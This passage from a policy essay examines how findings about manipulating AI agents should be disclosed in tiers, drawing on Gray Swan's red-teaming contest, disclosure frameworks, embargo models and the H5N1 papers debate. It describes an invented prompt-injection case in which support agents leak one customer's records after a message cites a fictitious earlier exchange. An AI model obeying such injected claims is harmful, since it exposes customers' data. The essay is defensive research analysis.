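Gray Swan also sets different conditions for different contests. Kahn reports that its public contests use only models with safeguards. Its private contests for AI developers sometimes use models without safeguards, and participants are vetted and sign NDAs. Gray Swan has published less about what recipients of the March data may do with it. A complete set of conditions would cover what recipients may use the material for, where they must store it, and whether they may pass it on.

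Onward sharing matters because each additional person makes a leak more likely. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) assumes that each person who knows a secret has an independent 99.5% chance of keeping it. The chance that *n* people all keep it is then 0.995ⁿ, or about 61% for 100 people and 8% for 500. (The paper gives the risk of a leak among 100 people as 60%, but that is roughly the chance of no leak. The risk is 39%.) The 99.5% figure is made up, but the calculation shows why a tier that includes several large companies may not stay closed for long. Restrictions on recipients also don't affect what the original discoverer knows, and whoever wrote the 63 versions of the most successful template can presumably write more.

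Gray Swan announced no date for releasing the withheld attacks. That makes sense for a benchmark, which loses its value once developers can train on it, but it is harder to justify as a precaution against misuse, because attacks gradually become less effective as models improve. The full set worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A regime that withholds material for both reasons needs to specify which one applies to each item, because an item may remain useful as a test long after it stops being dangerous.

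Researchers can also tie release to an event instead of a date. Wasil and colleagues propose that a team with a sensitive finding write it up, timestamp the paper and store it in an encrypted private repository. When another team publishes something similar enough, the first team releases its own paper, with a statement explaining why it waited. The timestamp proves who was first. If nobody publishes within a set period, the team may release the paper anyway, and it can appeal for earlier release by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks. Preamble did something like this informally in 2022, when it published its account of prompt injection after others had found the flaw. This trigger is weak because it depends on publication. A criminal who rediscovers the technique will keep it secret, and the first team's paper will stay in the repository, where defenders can't read it.

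### Three written schemes

Three organisations have written schemes that make some of these decisions more explicit. The schemes are for other kinds of sensitive research, so they need some adaptation for agent manipulation.

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* is the simplest scheme to apply. It covers tests of whether AI models could help someone create a biological threat, and it sorts material by type. The public gets the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, also get detailed methods and fully specified threat models. Specific vulnerabilities go only to those who need them to make decisions, such as the model's developer. By default, material stays in the more restricted tier and moves to a wider one only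 when there is high confidence that sharing it is safe.

Some of the Forum's categories depend on a test's results. For example, a report would normally name the models tested, but might not if the test had revealed an exploitable weakness in one of them. The Forum also allows details of a vulnerability to circulate more widely after a patch or after a preset time, for which it suggests 12 months. That is a long time for AI agents, since the models in Gray Swan's contest were already several generations old by the end of 2026.

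RAND, an American policy research organisation, sorts by risk instead. Atanda, Nicotra, Sperisen and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, set out a process that begins before the research does. The lead researcher completes a short form with the proposal, then a longer one within eight weeks of starting, and repeats both at the end. Scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for consequences place the work in one of four groups:

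- **Low risk:** the research proceeds without restrictions.
- **Intermediate risk:** the researchers publish the results without hazardous details such as the method.
- **High risk:** they share the results only with selected people who need them.
- **Critical risk:** they do not do the research.

This is the only one of the three schemes that covers whether to create the finding at all, a useful question for anyone about to build an automated attack generator. The scores can mislead because, as Atanda and colleagues warn, the lowest band of likelihood can contain both a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance, a hundredfold difference in expected harm. Gray Swan gave all its data to two governments, but Atanda and colleagues also report an expert's warning that it is very difficult to control information after giving it to a government, even on a need-to-know basis.

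*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), by Vishwarupe, Flechais and two other Oxford researchers, proposes that the weight given to a safety claim depend on who can examine the evidence. Researchers submitting papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would have to list each safety claim they make about an advanced model and the evidence behind it. If the evidence is public, the claim would get full weight. If publication would be dangerous but a confidential panel can examine the evidence, the claim could still be strong, with qualifications. If nobody outside can examine it, researchers could mention the claim as context but could not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

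The rule targets developers who claim that their models are safe, but the same logic applies to people who have hijacked an agent, who usually claim the opposite. A security startup that announces a devastating attack but shows it to nobody gets publicity without anyone checking its evidence. Under a similar rule, it could report what it had observed but couldn't present the result as proof that a whole class of products is unsafe.

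### Over-classification

Over-classification means placing material in a more restricted tier than its danger warrants. The incentives favour it because people will blame a researcher if an attacker uses something the researcher published, but they can't easily trace a hijacking to a warning that a customer never received. Secrecy can also hide weak evidence or protect a product.

Cautious procedures also lead to more restriction. Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model's abilities for testing. The Forum still put those details in its trusted-network tier because there wasn't enough agreement to make them public. Under that procedure, a minority can keep a whole category restricted. Wasil and colleagues argue for caution because a researcher can publish a secret later but cannot take back a publication. That is true,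 but publishing later doesn't undo the attacks that defenders could have stopped if they'd had the information sooner.

Vishwarupe and colleagues have other people review the author's choice of tier. Authors justify the tier for each claim in writing, and ordinary reviewers check that the tier fits the claim. A confidential panel of five to seven people then examines the withheld material. If the panel finds it isn't sensitive enough to withhold, the panel can move it to a less restricted tier. Authors who refuse the change have their claim weakened, and the paper carries a "Restricted Claim" label. Asking for confidential review without a good-faith reason can lead to rejection.

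The panel also publishes a 200- to 500-word statement of its findings. In an invented example, a paper claims that a model's help with weapons stays below a danger threshold, based on 2,400 private prompts. The panel accepts the claim within its stated scope but reports that the automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample. This tells readers about a weakness in the evidence without revealing the prompts.

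This is a good answer to over-classification, but a conference panel would be too slow for many agent findings. The proposed pilot would handle at most five papers per cycle, at 40 to 60 hours of work each, while a vendor with a hijacked agent may need a decision within days. Independent reviewers are also hard to find in a small field. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude any reviewer who had written a paper with a submission's authors in the past five years. Employees of both government institutes co-wrote the Gray Swan paper, so the rule would bar those employees from judging Gray Swan's choice of tiers.

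RAND's process has a weaker check. Its leaders can convene a review board that includes outside experts, but they decide when to consult it and aren't bound by its advice. RAND also suggests logging each decision with the reasons for it and publishing anonymised case summaries or totals, both cheap enough for a small organisation to copy. If the totals showed that nothing moved to a more open tier, outsiders would have grounds to suspect over-classification.

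### Sorting an invented finding

Suppose a four-person startup tests customer-support agents from five vendors. It finds that if a message refers to an earlier exchange that never happened, an agent may attach another customer's records to its reply. The technique works on three of the five products, and on the weakest it succeeds in 30% of attempts. The startup has 40 working messages and a program that writes more. It might divide the finding like this, with time limits chosen for illustration:

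| Layer | First recipients | Conditions | Change of tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw | Everyone | None | Public from the first day |
| Affected products | The three vendors and the developers of their models | No public naming | Public once a vendor has told its customers, or after 30 days |
| Technique | The same companies and one government institute | Testing and repair only | Public after 90 days, or sooner if someone else publishes it |
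| Payloads | Each vendor and the developer of its model | No onward sharing | A few become public once they no longer work |
| Generator | Nobody outside the startup | The startup runs it for vendors on request | Reviewed every six months |

The public notice should describe the effect and a precaution: support agents can send one customer's records to another, so a person should approve attachments. It should not mention the invented exchange, because that phrase reveals the technique. If the startup scored the whole finding at 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, RAND's matrix would put it in the intermediate group and lead to much the same notice, with the results public and the method withheld. The matrix wouldn't provide a date for releasing the method, so the startup has to set one.

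Whether to name the products is harder to decide. Businesses that use them need to know, but there may be hundreds, and a group that large is unlikely to keep a secret. The startup should therefore treat any message to all of a vendor's customers as publication. Thirty days gives the vendor time to write instructions for turning attachments off. Customers can then protect themselves without waiting for a full repair, which may take much longer.

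Each vendor should get every payload that works on its product, including those the startup first wrote for a competitor's product. If the 40 messages are mostly rewordings, a few examples of each variant will be enough. The generator is the most dangerous part and the easiest to withhold, since a vendor can send its repaired agent to the startup for testing and get back the attack's success rate. This makes the startup the judge of whether the repair worked, but the government institute has the technique and could check some of the results with its own attacks. Until an outsider reproduces the attack, the startup should present the 30% as its own measurement on one product, not as a fact about support agents in general.

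The startup should also name an outside reviewer before it contacts anyone. The reviewer could move a layer to a more open tier or extend a deadline, and the startup should log each decision. A vendor that wants more time would then ask the reviewer instead of the startup, which may hope to sell that vendor its services.

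## When should withholding help defenders more than attackers?

The startup in the invented example withholds its technique from the public for 90 days. That is only worth doing if it hinders attackers more than it hinders the defenders who haven't been told. A legal scholar, several economists and two AI governance researchers have tried to work out when this is true, mostly starting from ordinary software flaws.

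### Obscurity and loose lips

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) tries to explain how the programmers' saying "there is no security through obscurity" and the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" can both be good advice. Swire rates how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, each as high or low. For open-source software, Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders more, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and knowing about them prompts programmers to improve the code. For the location of land mines, disclosure helps attackers more, because an army has little to learn from outsiders about where it buried them. When disclosure would help both sides a lot, it makes sense to share the information only with selected defenders, which is the basic case for tiered disclosure.

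Swire's model contains no numbers, which is why Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls it "semi-mathematical". It identifies what makes a secret lose its value, including how much an attacker learns from each attack. An attacker who emails an AI support agent can read the reply, adjust the wording and send another message a minute later, whereas someone who steps on a land mine rarely gets a second try. By Swire's reasoning, secrecy about an agent's weakness should therefore lose its value quickly.

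Swire also concluded that computer security and physical security don't differ in principle. Aitel (2004), replying on a security mailing list, called this "simply wrong", and pointed out that you would know if someone had stolen your chair today but might not know if someone had hacked your computer. His objection seems to add a factor Swire left out rather than refute him. If defenders can't see attacks, they can't tell when a secret has stopped protecting them. This problem is severe for agent manipulation, because a hijacked agent can also hide the attack from its user.

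A vendor can also want secrecy for reasons unrelated to security. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates whether secrecy makes anyone safer from whether it helps a company against its rivals. A vendor asking for a longer embargo may have both motives.

### How long to give the vendor

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treat the embargo as a way to influence the vendor. In their model, a public-interest body such as CERT/CC chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then chooses when to release a patch. The vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, so the public body does better to set a shorter embargo than the vendor wants. Sometimes the vendor releases the patch exactly on the deadline. A longer embargo doesn't reliably produce a better patch.

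If some users can protect themselves with workarounds before a patch exists, the case for a short embargo is stronger. But the total harm can also rise, because users who can apply a workaround leave those who can't worse off. Businesses that use AI agents are divided in the same way. A bank's security team can switch off an agent's email tool the afternoon it reads a warning, while a dental practice may not know that its booking agent has one.

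In this model, a deadline is useful because the vendor could fix the flaw sooner if it tried. If the vendor doesn't know how to fix the flaw, a shorter deadline only means attackers learn about it sooner.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related result by considering the attacker's side. In its model, a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, and users decide whether installing it is worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for unknown flaws takes the hacker little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, the update reveals a flaw the hacker probably would not have found and can now use against everyone who hasn't installed it.

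### Why AI research may be a worse case

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two critics, both master's students at Brown University, rebuilt the model and published it to show that the delay was futile. One of them also drew on software security, contrasting OpenAI's wait of several months with the month or so that is common for software flaws.

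Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that both sides of the debate over publishing AI research borrowed too freely from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a patch usually takes only weeks, fixes the flaw completely and is installed automatically. They contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, so locksmiths who read the paper could do little about the problem, and they called its author irresponsible.

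On the attackers' side, they ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether those attackers could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a finding but not discover it. For the startup's technique, these are people who can write a persuasive email but wouldn't have thought of making up an earlier exchange.

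Disclosure also helps defenders less if they have already found the flaw or can't act on it. The benefit further depends on how many people will start working on a solution, whether one exists, and how easily it spreads. Shevlane and Dafoe expect solutions to AI misuse to be harder to find and spread because the misuse so often exploits social habits. For example, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising colleagues by their voices, which nobody can patch and few would want to. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

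Agent manipulation falls between the two. The email that falsely claims a department head's approval exploits ordinary trust, much as the fake phone call does. But the target is software, and its owner can take away its permission to issue refunds without changing how humans trust one another. If a vendor hosts the model, a fix can also reach every customer at once. So the pessimism seems right about repairing the model's judgement but too strong about limiting what a fooled agent can do.

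Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good rule for deciding how to behave, but it doesn't help much in predicting how long a finding will stay secret. A researcher choosing an embargo has to allow for others who don't follow the rule and may publish first, as Preamble found in 2022.

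### How often someone else finds the same flaw

There don't seem to be any good measurements of rediscovery for agent manipulation. Two estimates for software, both published in 2017, differ greatly.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined bug records for the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They looked for serious flaws that at least two independent parties had reported, and found 340 among 2,679 flaws, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones.

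In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used rare data, 14 years of records on about 200 flaws that a private group had found and built working attacks on. They measured how often outsiders found and disclosed a flaw the group was keeping secret. The median rate was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days.

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Herr and colleagues counted overlap among people who report flaws to vendors. These people often search the same product with similar automated tools. Ablon and Bogart counted overlap between those people and a group looking for flaws worth keeping, possibly by different methods. Flaws that are easier to find probably also overlap more. Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that duplicates turned up for 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of the next tier.

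Both sets of figures are also probably too low. People have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is public, so Herr and colleagues could observe rediscovery only until then, which for an open-source project might be a week. Even within that period the records are incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The results also depend on what counts as a duplicate. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of slides Herr, Ablon and colleagues presented together before the final revision, gave Chrome's rate as 6.2%.

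RAND's 90-day figure is low partly because of how Ablon and Bogart calculated it. They split the 14 years into equal windows and took the median rediscovery rate across them. Shorter windows are more likely to contain no rediscovery, and the median for 30-day windows was zero, which can't mean that a secret is perfectly safe for a month. They also estimate that an attack lasts 6.9 years on average. If the risk of discovery is constant, as they assume, that average implies about a 13% chance of discovery in the first year, more than twice their headline figure.

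Neither team could count people who found a flaw and kept quiet, though they are the main concern during an embargo. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* likewise notes that critics' concern isn't quite how often secret flaws become public.

Agent techniques may well be rediscovered faster than any of these software flaws, because searching for them takes no special tools and a single template can work on many models. They can also be quicker to use. The private group in the RAND study needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working attack, while an attack on an agent can be an email, which takes far less time to write. Preamble's secret lasted about four months, which would mean roughly three rediscoveries a year, but that is only one case, and people remember it because the secret got out.

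The public part of a tiered disclosure may help others find the flaw even sooner. Experienced attack developers told Ablon and Bogart that a hint about which piece of code contains a flaw can be enough for others to find it. The startup's notice about support agents and misdirected records is a hint of this kind.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a researcher can either publish everything today or tell a circle of insiders today and everyone else after an embargo of *T* days. Anyone who learns of the flaw needs *F* days to install a fix. A share *s* of the exposed systems belongs to outsiders. Attackers obtain the finding at a constant rate *r*, which combines rediscovery and leaks.

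The finding stays secret for an average of (1 − e^(−rx))/r of the first *x* days. Insiders are exposed only if attackers get the finding before day *F*, and then only until their fix is in place. Outsiders start their fix when the embargo ends, so they are exposed for the next *F* days, plus any days during the embargo when attackers already had the finding.

With a 60-day fix and a 90-day embargo, the average exposure in days is:

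| | Formula | r = 0.35 a year | r = 6.2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if published today | F | 60 | 60 |
| Insiders, under embargo | F − (1 − e^(−rF))/r | 1.7 | 22 |
| Outsiders, under embargo | F + T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r | 64 | 104 |
| Outsider share at which the embargo stops helping | | 94% | 46% |

All these inputs are illustrative. At the lower rate, attackers have an 8% chance of getting the finding within 90 days, slightly below the three-month rediscovery figure for Chrome. At the higher rate, the chance is 78%, and the secret lasts 59 days on average.

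At the lower rate, the embargo spares each insider about 58 days of exposure and adds about 4 for each outsider, so it reduces average exposure unless nearly everyone is an outsider. At the higher rate, it spares each insider 38 days and adds 44 for each outsider. The published estimates for software all support an embargo in this model. It reduces average exposure unless outsiders make up more than 99% of the total using RAND's yearly figure, or more than 86% using the three-month figure for Android.

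The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The embargo lasts at least as long as insiders need for the fix.
- The fix works completely and takes everyone the same time, whether or not the flaw is public.
- The rate *r* stays constant, although Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came in the first month.
- Outsiders hear nothing until day *T*, even if attacks have begun.
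- All systems matter equally, and a day when one criminal knows the technique is as bad as a day when everyone does.

Some of these matter a great deal. Changing one thing at a time moves the outsider share at which the embargo stops helping:

| Change | r = 0.35 | r = 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 46% |
| The embargo ends on day 60 | 97% | 63% |
| Publicity halves the time a fix takes | 88% | 15% |
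| A two-day precaution replaces the 60-day fix | 35% | 4% |
| A secret finder does a tenth of the harm of publication | 99% | 93% |

Ending the embargo on day 60 helps because insiders have finished their repairs by then, and further silence only delays outsiders. The third row reflects Arora and colleagues' account of how publicity puts pressure on vendors. If publicity speeds up vendors that much, withholding a finding that will soon leak has little benefit.

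The last two rows support opposite choices, and the decision may depend on them. When people can protect themselves in two days, such as by switching off attachments, it is very hard to justify making them wait 90 days for the news. This supports the startup's choice to publish a precaution on the first day and withhold only the technique. But if a lone criminal who rediscovers the technique does far less damage than a crowd that reads about it, an embargo on the technique is worthwhile even when the secret leaks fast. A criminal who sells or automates the technique would bring the harm closer to that of publication.

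If no fix exists, an embargo doesn't delay anyone's repairs, so outsiders lose nothing by it. Everyone gains the days for which the secret holds, about 86 of the 90 at the lower rate and 46 at the higher. Permanent secrecy then looks even better, since it lasts 1/*r* on average, which is nearly three years or 59 days. This matches Shevlane and Dafoe's view that publication helps least where defenders have no remedy. But secrecy only postpones the harm, and the case for it holds only if nobody would have found a remedy had more people known about the problem. With agents, there is also nearly always the crude remedy of removing the tool the attacker wants to use. The two-day row of the table applies to a business that would accept that loss.

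Telling more defenders lowers *s* but raises *r*. Suppose rediscovery alone runs at 0.35 a year and each recipient company adds 0.02, roughly a 2% chance of a leak per year (an invented figure). About 290 recipients would then raise the total to the higher rate of 6.2. Ten recipients who together protect 60% of systems would leave the average system exposed for about 28 days, while the 290 would leave it exposed for about 31 days even if they protected 90%.

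The benefit of adding a recipient depends on how many systems it can protect. At the lower rate, with half of all systems already covered, adding a company that protects fewer than about one system in 400 makes the average worse. A vendor that can update every customer's agent easily meets that threshold. A small business that runs a single agent almost never will, so it is better off with a public warning and instructions for switching off the tool.

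## What did the gain-of-function debates show about partial publication?

An embargo that favours insiders works only if the withheld part of a finding can reach the right people. In 2011 an American advisory board recommended this approach for two papers on bird flu, but nobody could find a workable way to do it. The argument that followed shaped US policy on dangerous biology for the next 15 years.

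Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent or toxin so that it causes more disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Biologists also use the term for any mutation that gives an organism a new property. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, blames this double meaning for a decade of confusion. In 2021, for example, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, a senior official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), shouted at each other over whether the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required special review.

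### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 influenza virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from birds. It did not spread between humans, and two NIH-funded teams wanted to know which genetic changes might allow it to. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team produced a virus that passed through the air between ferrets, the animals researchers most often use to study human influenza.

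Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any journal had published it. He called the experiment "stupid" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. So the existence of the finding was already public when people began to discuss withholding the details.

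Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. Both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government and has no legal power over journals. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at this stage over the risk of misuse.

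In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers only after removing the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board worried more, at least at first, about deliberate misuse than about accidents in laboratories that tried to copy the work. The board's chair said it didn't mean to keep the details from people with a legitimate need to know. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a two-tier disclosure plan in which the redacted papers would appear in March 2012 and authorised researchers would receive the full methods.

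The board objected to publishing the specific mutations because it feared they would help someone build a weapon from influenza. It thought the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds were too small to justify that risk. Scientists who wanted full publication could answer that the mutations were also the most useful part for public health. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that both teams had been looking for genetic markers that laboratories could watch for in circulating viruses. Laboratories would need to know the markers to do this.

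Both sides were therefore arguing over the same few details, and no redaction could have satisfied them both. The laboratories that monitor influenza are also spread across many countries, so a large group had a legitimate need to know, which made a leak more likely.

### No way to deliver the rest

The restricted tier faced legal obstacles while it was still a proposal. US export rules exempt basic research intended for open publication. Methods held back from publication can lose that exemption, so an American scientist might have needed a licence to send them to a foreign laboratory. If a federal agency had held the methods instead, anyone could have requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which has no general exception for dangerous but unclassified information. Classifying the methods would have prevented their release under the Act, but it would also have shut out most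 of the foreign laboratories that needed them. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised manuscript to *Science*.

No organisation had the authority to decide, for the whole world, who had a legitimate need for the withheld details, though someone would also have had to do so. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that publishing the complete papers after a delay would be better than publishing partial ones quickly. By the time the advisory board met again in March, redaction "wasn't going to fly", in the words of Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), and the board had to choose between full publication and none.

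The board considered revised manuscripts at that meeting. Fouchier's new version made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus. The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The reversal doesn't prove that the details were harmless, because the manuscripts had changed, the option the board preferred in December was no longer available, and a third of the voters still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. Nobody is known to have used the papers to make a weapon, but that is little reassurance because few people have the skills and equipment to try. The board's mistake was to recommend a restricted tier before anyone had agreed to run it. As a result, the papers came out two or three months later than the redacted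 versions would have, which was a fairly short delay.

The research itself stopped for much longer. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended their studies as safe and important but said they wanted time to find solutions. They did not end the pause until January 2013, after the NIH had drafted rules for funding such experiments and some countries had met the conditions for resuming them. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, a retired judge's account of the affair, found that there was still no consensus on how to oversee this kind of research.

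### A toxin with no known antidote

Another group soon published part of a finding without promising the wider field restricted access to the rest. In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of the California Department of Public Health, reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism made an unfamiliar toxin. None of the standard antitoxins, which cover types A to G, neutralised it in their mouse tests. They named the toxin type H and published the discovery, but withheld the gene sequence because they believed there was no treatment.

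In 2015 Susan Maslanka, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and colleagues reported that existing type A antitoxin completely neutralised the toxin, whose gene looked like a hybrid of the genes for types A and F. Doctors were already using combined products containing that antitoxin to treat botulism.

For about 20 months, the scientific literature described a lethal toxin as having no remedy, although hospitals already had one. The harm from this is hard to measure. No outbreak occurred in which a doctor needed to know about the remedy, and the sequence alone wouldn't have shown that it worked, because someone still had to test the antitoxin against the toxin itself. But other specialists could have seen from the sequence that the toxin resembled type A and suggested repeating that test. Withholding the sequence therefore made it harder to check the claim that no remedy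 existed, which was the reason for withholding it.

The same thing could easily happen with AI agents. A researcher might withhold a technique because no defence seems to stop it, even though a vendor or another laboratory already has one that does. It would be sensible to have someone independent try the available defences before agreeing to a long embargo.

### From the journal to the grant

After the H5N1 papers, the US government turned its attention to an earlier stage, the decision to fund an experiment. In March 2012, shortly after the board's second vote, it issued a policy covering federally funded work with 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Agencies had to check whether a proposal might produce any of seven effects, such as making an agent spread more easily. If they couldn't reduce the risk enough, they could refuse funding.

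In February 2013, a year after the fight over redaction, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, added a stricter framework for funding H5N1 research. A project had to meet seven conditions to receive HHS money. One was that the virus could arise through natural evolution, which Epstein considers the most important condition because it ruled out inventing a threat in order to study it. Another was that the researchers expected to share the information broadly. This meant judging before the experiment whether its results would be too dangerous to share.

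Laboratory accidents pushed the government further in 2014. Federal laboratories shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild strain of influenza with H5N1. None of these accidents involved enhanced viruses, but they weakened the argument that the best laboratories could be trusted with such viruses. The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, urged colleagues to cut back on creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks and benefits objectively. Fouchier and Kawaoka joined a rival group, Scientists for Science, which replied that such research was safe and essential, and that its risks and benefits were hard to assess because its results were often unexpected.

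In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted until departments adopted review procedures under guidance that the White House issued in January 2017, which HHS did that December. The guidance replaced the expectation that results be "broadly shared" with one that they be "responsibly communicated". Epstein reads this change as recognising that broad sharing could sometimes make misuse more likely. The new wording allowed part of a result to be withheld but didn't make anyone responsible for looking after the withheld part.

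Controlling research through funding also depends on people recognising which projects need review. HHS reviewed four proposals in the seven years after its framework took effect. It approved two with changes, funded part of a third and rejected the fourth. But in a survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Some may have worked at the same institution, and others may have misunderstood the definition. If they understood it, HHS was not reviewing most of the relevant research.

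A new policy in May 2024 merged the existing rules and covered more kinds of experiment. It kept the phrase about responsible communication but dropped the condition that a pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. One critic complained to the *New York Times* that the government wouldn't give the public details of the risky research it evaluated (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, was cautiously optimistic that the policy wouldn't have a "chilling effect on needed research".

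The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an executive order that month telling agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and write new rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for tighter controls, cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other experts thought the wording was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies. The suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026), an article in Chinese. It is odd that tuberculosis made up so much of a list of pandemic risks, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

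### The policy of July 2026

The order led to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved on 20 July and released on 28 July. Earlier policies had required extra review of dangerous experiments. This one bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The policy covers any biological agent, not just those on a list.

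If a project might produce one of these outcomes, an independent review board has to confirm that it falls outside the ban before an agency can fund it. The board should normally decide within 90 days. Researchers who fail to report dangerous work can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy deals with communication in several places:

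- **The definition of harm:** serious consequences for society can include an information hazard, so an agency can weigh what an experiment would reveal before paying for it.
- **The plan for reducing risk:** safeguards for borderline projects include telling journal publishers about the work before submitting a manuscript.
- **Submission:** if a journal asks authors to identify such research, they must describe their precautions and any limits on information that their funding requires.
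- **Journals:** editors "could consider" a stricter review than ordinary peer review, but they don't have to.
- **Institutions:** universities and companies with federal funding must avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the security of the research.

Early notice to a journal would have helped in 2011, when editors were dealing with finished manuscripts and the press already knew about the virus. But the policy has no procedure for storing a redacted method or deciding who may read it. If the same two papers arrived today, the editors would have better documentation of the problem, but still no restricted tier for the details. The government's answer is that it wouldn't have funded the experiments. This may explain how ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which shares the policy's title,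 can include commitments both to safeguard knowledge about high-risk experiments and not to impede publication.

Supporters see the ban as overdue. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH's director called it the first explicit prohibition on research that can "significantly endanger American lives". Vangie Dennis, a healthcare consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), thought it emphasized reducing risk while maintaining support for science.

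The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are so broad that ending research in them would impede the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 policy, now thought the government intended to chill infectious disease research in general. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a digest of news coverage, Lipsitch says agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Much therefore depends on the guidance, which agencies had 120 days to write. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, kept flagged projects on hold until that guidance and the review board were in place.

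Stopping an experiment, unlike redacting its results, leaves no secret to keep, but defenders also lose the finding. The ban also covers only government-funded work. The policy encourages privately funded institutions to follow similar procedures, but requiring them to do so would take further legal action. That limit matters even more for AI agents, because a startup can test them with its own money and an ordinary customer account.

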